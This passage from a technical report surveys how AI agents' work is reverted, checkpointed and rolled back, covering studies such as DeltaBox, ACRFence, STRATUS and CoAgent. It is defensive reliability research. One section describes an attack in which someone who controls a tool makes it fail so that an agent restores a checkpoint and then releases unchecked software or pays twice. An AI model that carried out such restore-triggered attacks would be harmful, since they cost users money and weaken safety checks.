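The available figures do not show that people revert agents' work much more often than human work, but the measures are crude. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used data from public projects between December 2024 and July 2025 to follow pull requests (proposed changes to a project) for 90 days after they were accepted. The revert rate was 11.5 percent for people, 6.1 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 percent for Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5 and 12.5 percent, too close to the human rate to tell apart.

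*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) counted individual commits and found much lower rates. Claude Code's rate was 1.1 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for people in the same projects. Aider's was 0.17 percent, compared with 0.90 percent for people, and OpenHands' was 1.38 percent, compared with 1.03 percent.

Part of the gap between the studies may come from how Kraishan detected reverts. He searched for revert-style messages in later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so he could have counted commits that reverted something else in that file. He would also have missed commits that deleted the agent's code without mentioning a revert. People also choose which tasks to give to which agent, so the differences between products may partly reflect the tasks.

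*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent data from one software company. It covers 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90 percent of new ones. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, but the share reviewed by a person also fell, from 89 to 68 percent, so people may have missed some mistakes. The researchers note that reverts do not capture every defect and that a rising number of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts.

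*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) also warns that reverts may reflect a redesign instead of a defect. Other measures are less favourable to agents. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) tracked named pieces of code, such as functions, that later changes removed. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct it. Much of the repair evidently happens through new edits, which revert counts don't include.

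### How well agents undo their own mistakes

Agents are good at removing temporary work. Goel and colleagues traced 3,987 unneeded code blocks to the steps where agents wrote them, and only 154 came from exploring or debugging. Agents wrote most of the others as part of the fix.

Models are worse at recognising which parts of a finished patch are unnecessary. When asked to justify every block of their own patches and drop any they could not justify, they found only 35.5 percent of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they dropped was needed. An automatic method that reverted each block and kept the reversal if the available tests still passed found 67.3 percent. But more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and 11 percent of the shortened patches no longer solved the task. The tests did not cover everything the code had to do, so passing them was weak evidence that a reversal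 was safe.

Agents also rarely go back to an earlier version when a new approach fails. *TraceML* (2026) studied agents developing machine-learning programs over twelve hours. After falling below its best score, Codex recovered in 89 percent of cases, but the agents almost never recovered by returning to an earlier solution. They kept editing the current code instead, which often works but leaves parts of the failed approach behind.

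Agents sometimes write part or all of a correct fix and then undo it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) measures this by checking how much of a known correct fix the files contain after each edit. If an agent's files once contained 80 percent of the fix and now contain 50 percent, it has backtracked by 0.3. Model families backtrack by different amounts even when their success rates are similar. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found five runs in which an agent wrote a fix identical to the developers' and later overwrote it. Saving a checkpoint whenever the tests passed would have preserved the fix in all five. The researchers confirmed this with the benchmark's own tests, which an agent would not have in ordinary use, so in practice the method depends on the quality of the project's tests.

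A saved version helps only if someone notices that the work needs to be reverted. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests based on the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation completed only about half of the chains, because they built on earlier mistakes they had not noticed. They completed fewer than two in five chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. When asked to review the work, they could barely tell correct changes from incorrect ones. Starting afresh did not help by itself, but a single outside message that something was wrong recovered part of the loss. The signal to revert should therefore come from a test or a person, before the agent adds more commits that depend on the mistake.

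## Snapshots: restoring an agent's whole working environment

A program that loaded a file before it was reverted keeps using the mistaken version, which can mislead an agent. Suppose the online shop's agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own test copy of the shop's website. If someone restores the refund file while the test website is running, the site's refunds will still be 10 percent too low, so the agent may conclude that the restored file is wrong and edit it again.

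Restoring only the running programs causes the opposite problem, because their memory no longer matches the files, which have since changed (Dong, Du et al., *DeltaBox*, 2026). A snapshot therefore has to capture files and memory at the same moment. Without one, the agent has to restart its programs and repeat every earlier action, which takes longer the more actions it has taken.

### Three recovery boundaries

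Wu and colleagues examined 12 agent systems that save checkpoints and found three kinds of recovery boundary.

| Boundary | Example | When it saves | What it restores | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | LangGraph | After each round of steps | Conversation, intermediate results and pending steps | Files and running programs |
| Workspace | Cline | After file edits and terminal commands | Project files, task history or both | Running programs, installed software and files elsewhere |
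| Operating system or virtual machine | E2B | When the developer's code requests it | Files and memory in the sandbox, including running programs | Everything outside the sandbox |

A framework is the software that runs the agent loop and tracks its progress. In LangGraph, a developer defines the work as a graph whose nodes perform operations such as querying the model or calling a tool. The developer can resume from any saved point, and LangGraph then reruns all the later nodes, including their tool calls.

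E2B provides cloud sandboxes. To make a snapshot, it briefly pauses the sandbox, copies its files and memory, and resumes it. Restoring the snapshot starts a new sandbox from the copy, and one snapshot can start many sandboxes.

E2B's snapshot has the widest boundary of the three, but it does not include the conversation if the framework runs on another machine. The team then also has to restore a framework checkpoint from the same moment.

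### How DeltaBox saves only the changes

Copying a whole sandbox is slow, and most of the copy is redundant. In the runs that Dong and colleagues recorded, each action changed an average of 12.2 percent of the memory and about 0.005 percent of the stored files. Their system, DeltaBox, saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint.

1. **Layered files.** DeltaBox keeps files in a stack of layers and allows changes only in the top one. When the agent edits a file from a lower layer, the new version goes into the top layer and the original stays as it was. This technique is known as copy-on-write. To make a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To roll back, it switches to the stack that it recorded at the checkpoint, again with an empty layer on top. The switch takes 0.19 milliseconds, however old the checkpoint is.
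2. **A frozen template process.** A process is a running program. Between actions, the agent's process in the sandbox forks, which means that the operating system creates a duplicate of it. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it as a template. To roll back, it stops the current process and forks the template, and the new process continues from just after the checkpoint. Forking is fast because the two processes share the same memory until one of them changes it.
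3. **A coordinator.** The coordinator pairs each stack of layers with its template. It captures both while no action is running, so they describe the same moment. It makes a checkpoint available only once the pair is complete, so a crash halfway through cannot leave half a checkpoint for someone to restore. After a rollback, it sends the process no commands until the files are also back.

Linux already had layered files, but it fixed the stack of layers at the start. Changing it meant closing every open file, which in practice meant restarting the agent's process. Dong and colleagues modified this part of Linux so that the stack can change while programs are running.

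When DeltaBox kept all of its templates, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints, so it also writes each process to disk in the background and can discard templates it has not used recently. Restoring from disk takes 9.29 milliseconds. Forking can also break network connections that are open, so a separate process holds them.

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with E2B and CubeSandbox, which both take snapshots of whole virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside a real one). They tested all three on their own server, using recorded runs of an agent that repairs software.

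| | DeltaBox | E2B | CubeSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean work per checkpoint | 10.83 ms | 1,072 ms | 840 ms |
| Mean time to restore | 1.86 ms | 425 ms | 644 ms |
| Share of run time spent saving and restoring | 1–2% | 41.5% | 46.3% |

Saving and restoring took between 39 and 51 percent of the run time with E2B and CubeSandbox, depending on the software project. DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds of checkpoint work caused no delay, because the agent was waiting for the model's next response anyway.

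DeltaBox is fast partly because it restores less. It runs many attempts inside one virtual machine and does not save the operating system's kernel or files outside the task's own folder. If the agent changes a system setting elsewhere on the machine, a DeltaBox rollback leaves the change in place, while restoring the whole machine would remove it. For someone who wants to undo a single mistake, restoring the whole machine is safer, and half a second is fast enough.

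Some sandboxes can be restored without saving their running programs. For this to work, *TenonAgent* (2026) requires every action to start a new process and end all the processes it started. Anything that later actions need must be in designated folders, and the conversation and task progress must be outside the sandbox. A new sandbox with the same folders can then replace the old one. If the agent needs a web server to stay on between actions, TenonAgent keeps the whole sandbox running instead.

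### Searching several paths

Millisecond rollback matters most when an agent returns to an earlier state on purpose, as in a tree search. The agent tries one possible repair, tests it, goes back and tries another. It then continues from whichever state looks most promising. Each return requires a restore.

The runs in the DeltaBox comparison averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores over 30 rounds of search. At the mean times in the table, these take about 40 seconds in total on either E2B or CubeSandbox. With DeltaBox, the agent waits about 0.05 seconds in total.

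Tests can leave behind temporary files that might affect the next attempt. DeltaBox can save a checkpoint before the tests, record their result and then restore the checkpoint. It can also start up to 64 copies of one state in parallel, at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. This helps with training, where a model often attempts the same task many times.

The comparison measured only speed. It replayed recorded runs, so it does not show whether an agent with more time to search would find better repairs.

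Searching is also safe only while its effects stay inside the sandbox. If an agent explores five paths and emails the same customer on each, the customer receives five emails. Dong and colleagues suggest either delaying such outputs, using transactions on the remote service, or compensating afterwards. Delay is best for a search, because the agent can choose a path and then send one email.

### What an agent should keep after a rollback

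Restoring the conversation along with the files keeps the two consistent, but it also erases the agent's record of what went wrong, so the agent may repeat the mistake. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, restore both the environment and the conversation but give the agent a short memory with four parts:

- the objective of the task
- facts about the environment, including options that earlier attempts ruled out
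- the milestones that earlier attempts reached
- the reason the last attempt failed

The memory omits the agent's current situation, because the rollback has just changed it. For the shop's agent, the memory would include "the refund formula is in refunds.txt" but not "the test website is running."

In this method, the model also reviews its own progress to decide whether to roll back. It does this when the agent asks for help, and otherwise every four to eight steps. To roll back, it looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.

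Yu and colleagues tested the method with three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require web searches and other tools. It raised the average success rate by 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points over the same agent without recovery. It also beat the best other recovery method by 3.0 to 11.4 points on average. Agents used rollback sparingly, about once per task in the science experiments.

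Rollback and the memory each helped only slightly alone, but much more together. In the science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9 percent of tasks without recovery, 69.4 percent with rollback alone, 70.5 percent with the memory alone and 76.8 percent with both.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, found a larger effect on 82 engineering tasks. Their system lets the agent choose a checkpoint, restores the files and the conversation, and adds a summary of what the agent learned. They also tested the system with one part removed at a time.

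| Version, using GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no lessons | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than never rolling back. The agent no longer had a record of its later changes, but those changes were still on the disk.

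One task shows how the full system helps. The agent had to repair a software library and then generate a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. With the wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote these six with valid images. An agent that carried on from there made new broken files, but they did not match the originals. An agent that started over got the originals back but lost its library repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. The agent with rollback returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program. It kept its repairs, noted the danger of the setting and completed the task.

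The conditions favoured rollback because an automatic checker described the first unmet requirement after each submission, so the agent knew that something was wrong. Many tasks also included operations that ordinary tools cannot undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks from other researchers, the gain was smaller, from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. The system restores only files in the workspace, so the state of a running program could still fail to match them.

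Most published recovery methods have less evidence behind them. None of the 27 works on recovery in the survey *Always-On Agents* reports how often recovery succeeds, how much state it loses or what resources it uses.

A rollback also does little about a fault in the agent's plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the causes of 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the restore. The median fault appeared 18 percent of the way through the run, long before its symptoms, so a recent checkpoint would often have contained it. In 72 percent of the runs, the agents had evidence of the error before they failed, but they rarely acted on it. Lessons from a failed attempt may therefore help, provided the agent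 draws the right ones.

### Why a correct restore can lead to a wrong continuation

Wu and colleagues describe what a restore produces with a formal model. An agent system consists of components such as the conversation, the files and the running tools. A checkpoint saves a set *K* of these components, so *K* is the recovery boundary. If someone restores the checkpoint at time *t*, the agent continues from

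*X* = ((*sᵢ* for each component *i* in *K*), (*ρⱼ* for each component *j* outside *K*), *Wₜ*)

Here *sᵢ* is the saved state of a component inside the boundary. *ρⱼ* is the state of a component outside the boundary, and may be its latest state or a fresh start. *Wₜ* is the outside world at the time of the restore, because a rollback does not change it.

Each part of the state that an agent carries across a restore can be correct even though the combination has never existed. Wu and colleagues therefore require execution continuity, which means that all the parts together could have come from one uninterrupted run.

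In the paper's main example, an agent removes malware from a software project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. Someone then restores the files from before the cleanup, but the agent keeps the scan result. The agent may now release the infected files as safe. The scan was genuine and the restore worked correctly, but the result describes files that are no longer there.

Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which a restore can break continuity:

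- **Missing internal state.** The checkpoint omits a component that the agent needs in order to continue safely. In the malware example, the file checkpoint does not include the agent's record of the scan.
- **Inconsistent saved states.** The checkpoint combines components from different moments. The conversation may come from after a successful test, for instance, and the files from before the repair that made the test succeed.
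- **An outdated view of the outside world.** The agent resumes with an old list of recipients and sends a confidential document to someone who has left the company.
- **A different outcome on replay.** The agent repeats a step and gets another result. If it tests a random sample of features, the second sample may miss a defect that the first one found.
- **Forgotten external effects.** The agent creates a new password for a cloud service, and the rollback erases its record of doing so. It creates another, and the first stays active without anyone keeping track of it.

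To measure how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks in each of five frameworks. They restored one random checkpoint from each run and repeated the later steps where necessary. The table shows the share of runs with each failure.

| Framework | Missing internal state | Inconsistent saved states | Outdated outside view | Different outcome on replay | Forgotten external effects |
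|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

E2B avoided the two internal failures because it saves files and memory together. Hermes and Cline had many inconsistent states because they can restore files and conversation to different moments. CrewAI, which like LangGraph saves only the framework's state, had no outdated views because it saved its checkpoints before the agent consulted anything outside.

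These figures count hazards, many of which might never cause harm. Wu and colleagues recorded a failure whenever the mismatch affected something that could change the task's outcome, even if the agent might have noticed and corrected it. The low rate of forgotten external effects also reflects the tasks tested, few of which involved outside services. An agent that issues refunds all day would forget such effects much more often.

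Some mismatches come from vague wording in the saved state. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions such as "now", "current state" and "previous run", which can mean something different after a restore. An agent can avoid this by recording the actual time, file version or account name.

An attacker who controls a tool or service the agent relies on can exploit the same failures without touching the checkpoint. Making that tool or service fail at the right moment may prompt a restore. In demonstrations by Wu and colleagues, agents released unchecked software, set up mail forwarding on the wrong account and paid an invoice twice.

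### Logging irreversible calls

Saving a checkpoint immediately after every external action does not fully solve the problem, because a crash can come between the action and the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 workflows at this point. When the workflow acted first and recorded the action afterwards, recovery failed in 90 cases, typically because the agent acted again. When it recorded the action first, recovery failed in 93 cases, because the agent could then skip an action it had never carried out.

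Services often guard against repeated requests with an idempotency key, a label that marks two requests as the same. An ordinary program can send the same key again after a crash. An agent that resumes from a snapshot taken before the request writes a new request, often with a new key, so the service treats it as separate from the first.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. In each of ten trials, they restored a checkpoint from before a completed transfer, and the agent made the transfer again. The agent did not repeat the transfer in any of ten runs without a restore.

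They propose a program, ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. The log has to be outside the recovery boundary, since a restore would otherwise erase it. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details such as request labels and times. There are three possible responses:

- If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without carrying out the action again.
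- If the purpose is different, for example because the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call and displays the earlier one. The agent can proceed only by explicitly starting a new branch.
- If the call would reuse an approval that is valid only once, ACRFence informs the agent before it makes the call.

Suppose the shop restores a checkpoint from before its agent issued the three refunds. If the agent issues the same refunds again, ACRFence returns the original confirmations without sending more money. If the agent reads the manager's request correctly this time and tries to pay the full amounts, ACRFence blocks the calls and displays the earlier payments, so the agent or a person can see that each customer is owed only the missing 10 percent.

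Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, so its error rate is unknown. The comparing model could mistake a new payment for an old one, or an attacker could deceive it. A service can protect single-use approvals more simply, without a model, by keeping a list of the ones already used. In their test, a service that kept such a list rejected every attempt to reuse an approval, while a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted both attempts.

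### A contract for resuming work

Developers also need to know what their framework does when it resumes, and frameworks differ. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proposes a contract with six requirements:

1. **Continuation.** Work continues from the last recorded state.
2. **No repeated effects.** The framework never carries out a completed external action twice on the same branch.
3. **Faithful branches.** If someone returns to an earlier decision and gives a different answer, the new branch follows that answer.
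4. **Valid checkpoints.** The framework rejects invalid state instead of saving it.
5. **Single use.** Each request for a human decision accepts only one answer, unless someone deliberately starts a new branch.
6. **Consistent recovery.** The same saved records always lead to the same decision about which steps to repeat.

A framework that refused to resume at all would satisfy these requirements, so Khan adds that the work must eventually finish.

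The contract also requires a way to mark a new branch. Suppose a manager's approval reaches the framework twice. The second message may be an accidental duplicate, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request to try the step again on a new branch. Khan proves that if the two messages are identical, no rule can handle both cases correctly. ACRFence's requirement for an explicit branch addresses the same ambiguity.

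Khan tested the July 2026 versions of five frameworks. To make the results repeatable, he used simple programs instead of AI models and counted external actions in a log that the frameworks did not control.

| Framework | Does it repeat completed actions? | Does a new branch follow the new answer? | Does it reject invalid state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Not after a pause for a person, but it does after a crash | No, it reuses the first answer | No |
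| LlamaIndex Workflows | With one of its two methods, as its documentation warns | Yes | Yes |
| CrewAI | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| pydantic-graph | No, but it cannot resume after a crash in the middle of a step | Not tested | Yes |
| AutoGen AgentChat | No | Not tested | Yes, when loading |

A developer can plan for LlamaIndex's repeated steps because the documentation describes them. According to CrewAI's documentation, its checkpoint feature will not run completed work again, but in Khan's test it did. The framework also rebuilt its state from the beginning, so its final total was correct and only the separate log showed the repeated action. If that action had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the framework's records looked normal.

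LangGraph's reuse of the first answer could do just as much harm. If a manager approves a refund, then returns to that decision and refuses it, LangGraph acts on the approval again. Khan reproduced this in all 80 runs with two Claude models.

LangGraph also failed when several processes answered the same approval request at once. With 16 processes, the approved action ran 16 times, in all ten repetitions and with both databases that Khan tried. LangGraph does not reliably record an approval as used until the approved step has finished. If that step waits two seconds for a payment service, a duplicate approval arriving in the meantime can trigger a second payment.

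Before the step begins, REMIT, Khan's add-on for LangGraph, can record in the shared database that the approval has been used. With this protection on, the action ran only once in every repetition, even when the competing processes were on different machines. The protection is off by default, so a team whose approvals release payments has to turn it on.

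## Reverting the configuration of running systems

Restoring a snapshot works well in a sandbox, but on the shop's live website it would erase every order placed since the snapshot. Operators of live systems therefore usually revert only the configuration, which specifies the programs to run, their versions and settings, and the number of copies of each.

### Desired state and control loops

In declarative configuration, operators write down the state they want, and a program called a controller keeps moving the system towards it. Kubernetes' *Controllers* uses the example of a thermostat. A person sets the desired temperature, and the thermostat compares it with the actual temperature and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. Kubernetes controllers run the same kind of loop continuously. If a program is meant to have three copies running and a machine failure stops one, a controller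 detects that only two remain and has another started.

Part of the description of the shop's website might look like this:

```
replicas: 3
image: shop-web:41
```

The first line sets the number of copies. The second names the image, a packaged version of the program. Suppose the shop's agent changes 41 to 42, and version 42 crashes on starting. Changing the line back to 41 is enough, because the controller computes the steps needed to dismantle the new copies and rebuild the old ones. Restoring the earlier text reverses a configuration change, however many operations the change set off.

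Kubernetes also keeps earlier revisions itself. Its *kubectl rollout undo* command returns a program to its previous revision, or to an older one that the operator selects by number. A revision covers the program's template, which includes the image, but not the number of copies or any settings stored in a separate object. If the agent had changed such settings along with the image, the command would start the old program with the new settings.

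### Fixes that disappear

Many teams keep the description in Git and use a second controller, such as the popular Argo CD, to copy it to the live system. By default, Argo CD checks for new commits every three minutes, according to its *Automated Sync Policy*. The shop can then undo a bad change with `git revert`, and the controller updates the live system to match.

A repair made directly on the live system doesn't last under this arrangement. Suppose version 42 is in Git and the website is down, so an engineer or an agent runs `kubectl rollout undo`. Version 41 starts and the site recovers. If Argo CD's self-heal setting is on, Argo CD then detects that the live system differs from Git and restores version 42.

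- With self-heal on, Argo CD puts version 42 back after about five seconds.
- With self-heal off, which is the default, version 41 keeps running until someone commits another change. Argo CD then applies the whole description again, including version 42. A colleague who only corrected a spelling mistake could bring the site down, hours after everyone thought the problem was over.

An agent that sees its repair vanish within seconds may conclude that its diagnosis was wrong and try something more drastic. To avoid this, Argo CD disables its rollback command while automatic updates are on. Plural, a company that sells tools for Kubernetes, advises either recording the rollback in Git as well or pausing automatic updates. In an emergency, the shop could pause automatic updates, roll back directly, revert the commit and then turn the updates back on. A less urgent revert can go through the same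 staged release as any other configuration change.

Reverting a commit can also leave some of its changes in place. To protect against accidents, Argo CD by default does not delete an object when its description disappears from Git. If the agent's commit added a new service, reverting the commit leaves the service running until someone removes it or turns on automatic deletion.

### STRATUS and the no-regression rule

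Reverting a configuration change is easy once someone knows which change caused the trouble. During an outage nobody may know, and an agent that tries one repair after another can make things worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs cloud services without human help and undoes each repair that fails. It has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing a failed repair, and the first two have read-only access.

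STRATUS needs a measure of how bad things are. The severity of a state *s* is

*μ(s)* = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| is the number of broken service agreements (promises to customers, such as a maximum response time), and |*L*| is the lost capacity, counted in unhealthy machines. The positive weights determine how much each item matters. With weights of 1, 3 and 5, a system with four alerts, two broken agreements and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 4 + 6 + 5 = 15. A complete crash has infinite severity.

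Each attempted repair is a transaction with four steps:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs at most 20 commands, during which no other agent may change the system.
3. It measures the severity again and keeps the result if the system is running and the severity is no higher than at the start.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with several repairs, including these three:

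| Repair | Severity during the repair | Decision | Severity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep | 9 |
| Upgrade to a working image | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep | 11 |
| Switch to a bad image | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 |

In the bad-image case, the agent stops all copies of the program, changes the image and starts three copies again. The severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Since 30 is more than 15, the undo agent restores the old image and the old number of copies, and the severity returns to 15. The successful upgrade also temporarily raised the severity, so a rule that stopped the agent at the first increase would have blocked it.

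The rule supports a simple lemma. If the severity is *b* when STRATUS detects the failure, it is never above *b* between transactions. The proof follows the system from one such moment to the next:

1. At the start, the severity is exactly *b*.
2. If an agent only reads, the state does not change, so the severity stays at or below *b*.
3. If a transaction ends and STRATUS keeps the result, the severity is no higher than when the transaction began. It was at most *b* then, so it is at most *b* now.
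4. If STRATUS undoes the transaction, the system returns to the state in which it began, where the severity was also at most *b*.

Every later state arises in one of these ways, so the bound always holds. Step 4 depends on a perfect undo. Steps 3 and 4 also need the lock that keeps other agents from changing the system during a transaction.

The guarantee does not rule out the agent making things worse. Chen and colleagues call the severities inside a transaction hidden, but they are hidden only from the other agents, and customers still experience the severity of 30. The limit of 20 commands restricts how many steps the agent can take, but not how much harm those steps do or how long they take. The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent changes it, whereas a real failure can spread while an agent is reading logs.

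The severity measure also misses the same errors as a canary that tracks only technical faults, so STRATUS would keep the shop's mistaken refund formula.

### The undo stack

STRATUS puts every change on a stack, along with the earlier state of the object it affected. The undo agent reverses the changes from newest to oldest. The order matters when an agent has changed the same thing twice. If it moved the website from version 41 to 42 and then to 43, undoing the newest change first restores 42 and then 41. In the opposite order, the site would end up on 42.

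The undo agent follows the stack mechanically, so its success does not depend on a model's judgement. It restores only the objects that the repair touched. For each one, it gives Kubernetes the recorded description, and the controllers change the running system to match.

STRATUS refuses any action that has no inverse, or replaces it with one that does. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead. It forbids deleting a namespace, which is a named group of objects in Kubernetes. It also forbids joining commands in one line, because a program can check a single command far more easily than an arbitrary script.

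Some of these restrictions also keep the agent from hanging on commands that open an interactive session and wait for input that never comes. Chen and colleagues estimate that 10.5 percent of the commands from STRATUS with GPT-4o would have hung without the checks.

The limit of 20 commands came from a test of performance, not safety. When the researchers raised the total steps allowed per problem from 3 to 10, the success rate of STRATUS with GPT-4o rose from 0 to about 54 percent. It hardly improved beyond 15 steps.

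Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is hard in practice. Restoring a description brings back the right number of programs in the right version, but does not restore what the old copies held in memory or reverse external effects. Their list of forbidden commands may also miss some destructive ones.

### What undo contributed

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that introduces faults into small cloud services. They then removed parts of STRATUS to see what each contributed. STRATUS used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

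| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.2% (9 of 13) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| One attempt only | 15.4% (2 of 13) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% (3 of 13) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |

Retries alone solved one extra problem, and undo solved six more. A failed repair apparently left the system in a state that was harder to fix than the original fault. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80 percent of the problems, and at least five times in more than 30 percent.

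Thirteen problems is a small sample, and the score is sensitive to how random the model's output is. The main result used the least random setting. With more randomness, the full system solved between 33 and 56 percent of the problems.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems both with and without undo, but only two when it had a single attempt. A flaw in the benchmark probably explains why undo made no difference. In eight of the problems, the fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected program, because the program that introduced the fault did not recognise the new copy. An agent could therefore solve these problems without undo by restarting each program in turn. In a real system, a wrong setting or a broken disk would still be there after a restart.

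### Newer models and overlapping faults

*SREGym*, which shares several authors with STRATUS, closes this loophole by hiding the source of the faults from agents and introducing defects that they have to repair. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5 percent of SREGym's 90 problems, the highest rate of any agent tested. *SREGym* attributes this to undo and retry but does not test STRATUS without them. Claude Code repaired 75.6 percent with the same model, so undo may add much less now that models make better first attempts.

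The order changed when *SREGym* added noise, meaning brief, unrelated faults that clear up by themselves. STRATUS fell to 61.1 percent, often because it ran out of time, while Claude Code stayed at 76.3 percent. Noise could also make STRATUS misjudge a repair, because it compares alerts before and after. It undoes a good repair if an unrelated alert appears and raises the severity, and it may keep a bad repair if an unrelated alert disappears. *SREGym* did not check how often this happened.

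Faults overlap even more in *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Over an hour, the researchers introduced about 60 faults into a running service, with around six active at any time. Many came from code or configuration changes, so rolling back was a possible remedy. Each fault lasted between four and twelve minutes, and the researchers started the agent every two minutes. They tested ten methods, not including STRATUS, and ran most of them with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

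No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults while they were active, and the most successful was a fixed set of rules that used no AI model. With Kimi K2.5, four methods left users with 24 to 50 percent more failed or slow requests than if nobody had acted. A no-regression rule is meant to prevent such harm, but with six faults active at once, it would be hard to tell whether a repair or a new fault had changed the severity.

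The schedule was deliberately harsher than an ordinary working hour, and stronger models have since appeared. In runs with only five faults, one agent fully handled 16.7 percent of them, compared with none in the long runs.

Two cases from the test involve a bad image, the same fault as in STRATUS's example. In the first, an agent found the service responsible and rolled it back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered before the fault was due to end. In the second, Claude Code also found the right service, but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the safety checks rejected. It chose the rollback with only two minutes of the fault left, too late for the repair to take effect. When a fault begins just after a release, a reasonable policy is to roll back the release first and diagnose the fault afterwards.

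### Several writers at once

STRATUS allows only one agent to change the system at a time, a rule that a company with many agents and engineers can't easily follow. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without it. On a live Kubernetes system, agent A had to find every program running a bad image and correct it, while agent B had to prepare a canary for one of those programs by copying its current image.

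1. A listed the programs. The canary did not exist yet.
2. B read the program's image, which was still the bad one.
3. B created the canary with the bad image.
4. A corrected the programs on its list, which did not include the canary.

Both agents reported success, and neither had made a reasoning error. The canary would have had the right image if either agent had finished before the other began. A severity check would not have helped, because the canary was not yet receiving traffic and so caused no alerts.

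Lyu and colleagues built ten such conflicts. Without coordination, agents reached a correct result in 13 percent of trials. The traditional remedy is to lock whatever an agent reads or writes until that agent finishes. Locking made the results far more reliable. However, agents read so widely that they constantly blocked each other, and working in parallel was only 1.04 times as fast as working in turn.

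Their own system, CoAgent, sets the order of the agents in advance but lets them work simultaneously. When one agent changes something that a later agent in the order has read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether its work is still valid. In the canary case, B received the notice, read the image again and corrected the canary with a single command. The two tasks took 33 seconds when run simultaneously, compared with 50 seconds when run in turn. Across the ten conflicts, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as working in turn but about 5 percentage points less reliable, because agents sometimes dismissed a notice that mattered.

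CoAgent also depends on undo. If two changes happen in the wrong order, it reverses them and applies them again. Before it acts, every tool that writes therefore has to save what its inverse will need. Actions with no inverse, such as payments, have to wait until all agents earlier in the order have finished.

Undoing one agent's work must also leave other agents' work in place. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes recording what each task reads and writes. When a task fails, the system would undo that task's changes and any tasks that read them, and let unrelated tasks continue. STRATUS's stack offers less protection, because restoring an object's recorded state also erases any later correction to that object.

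### The Kiro disruption at Amazon

Nearly all of this evidence comes from test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, reaches the same conclusion about the methods it covers, which include rolling back agents' actions. Public accounts of real failures are rare, and the best-known account is disputed.

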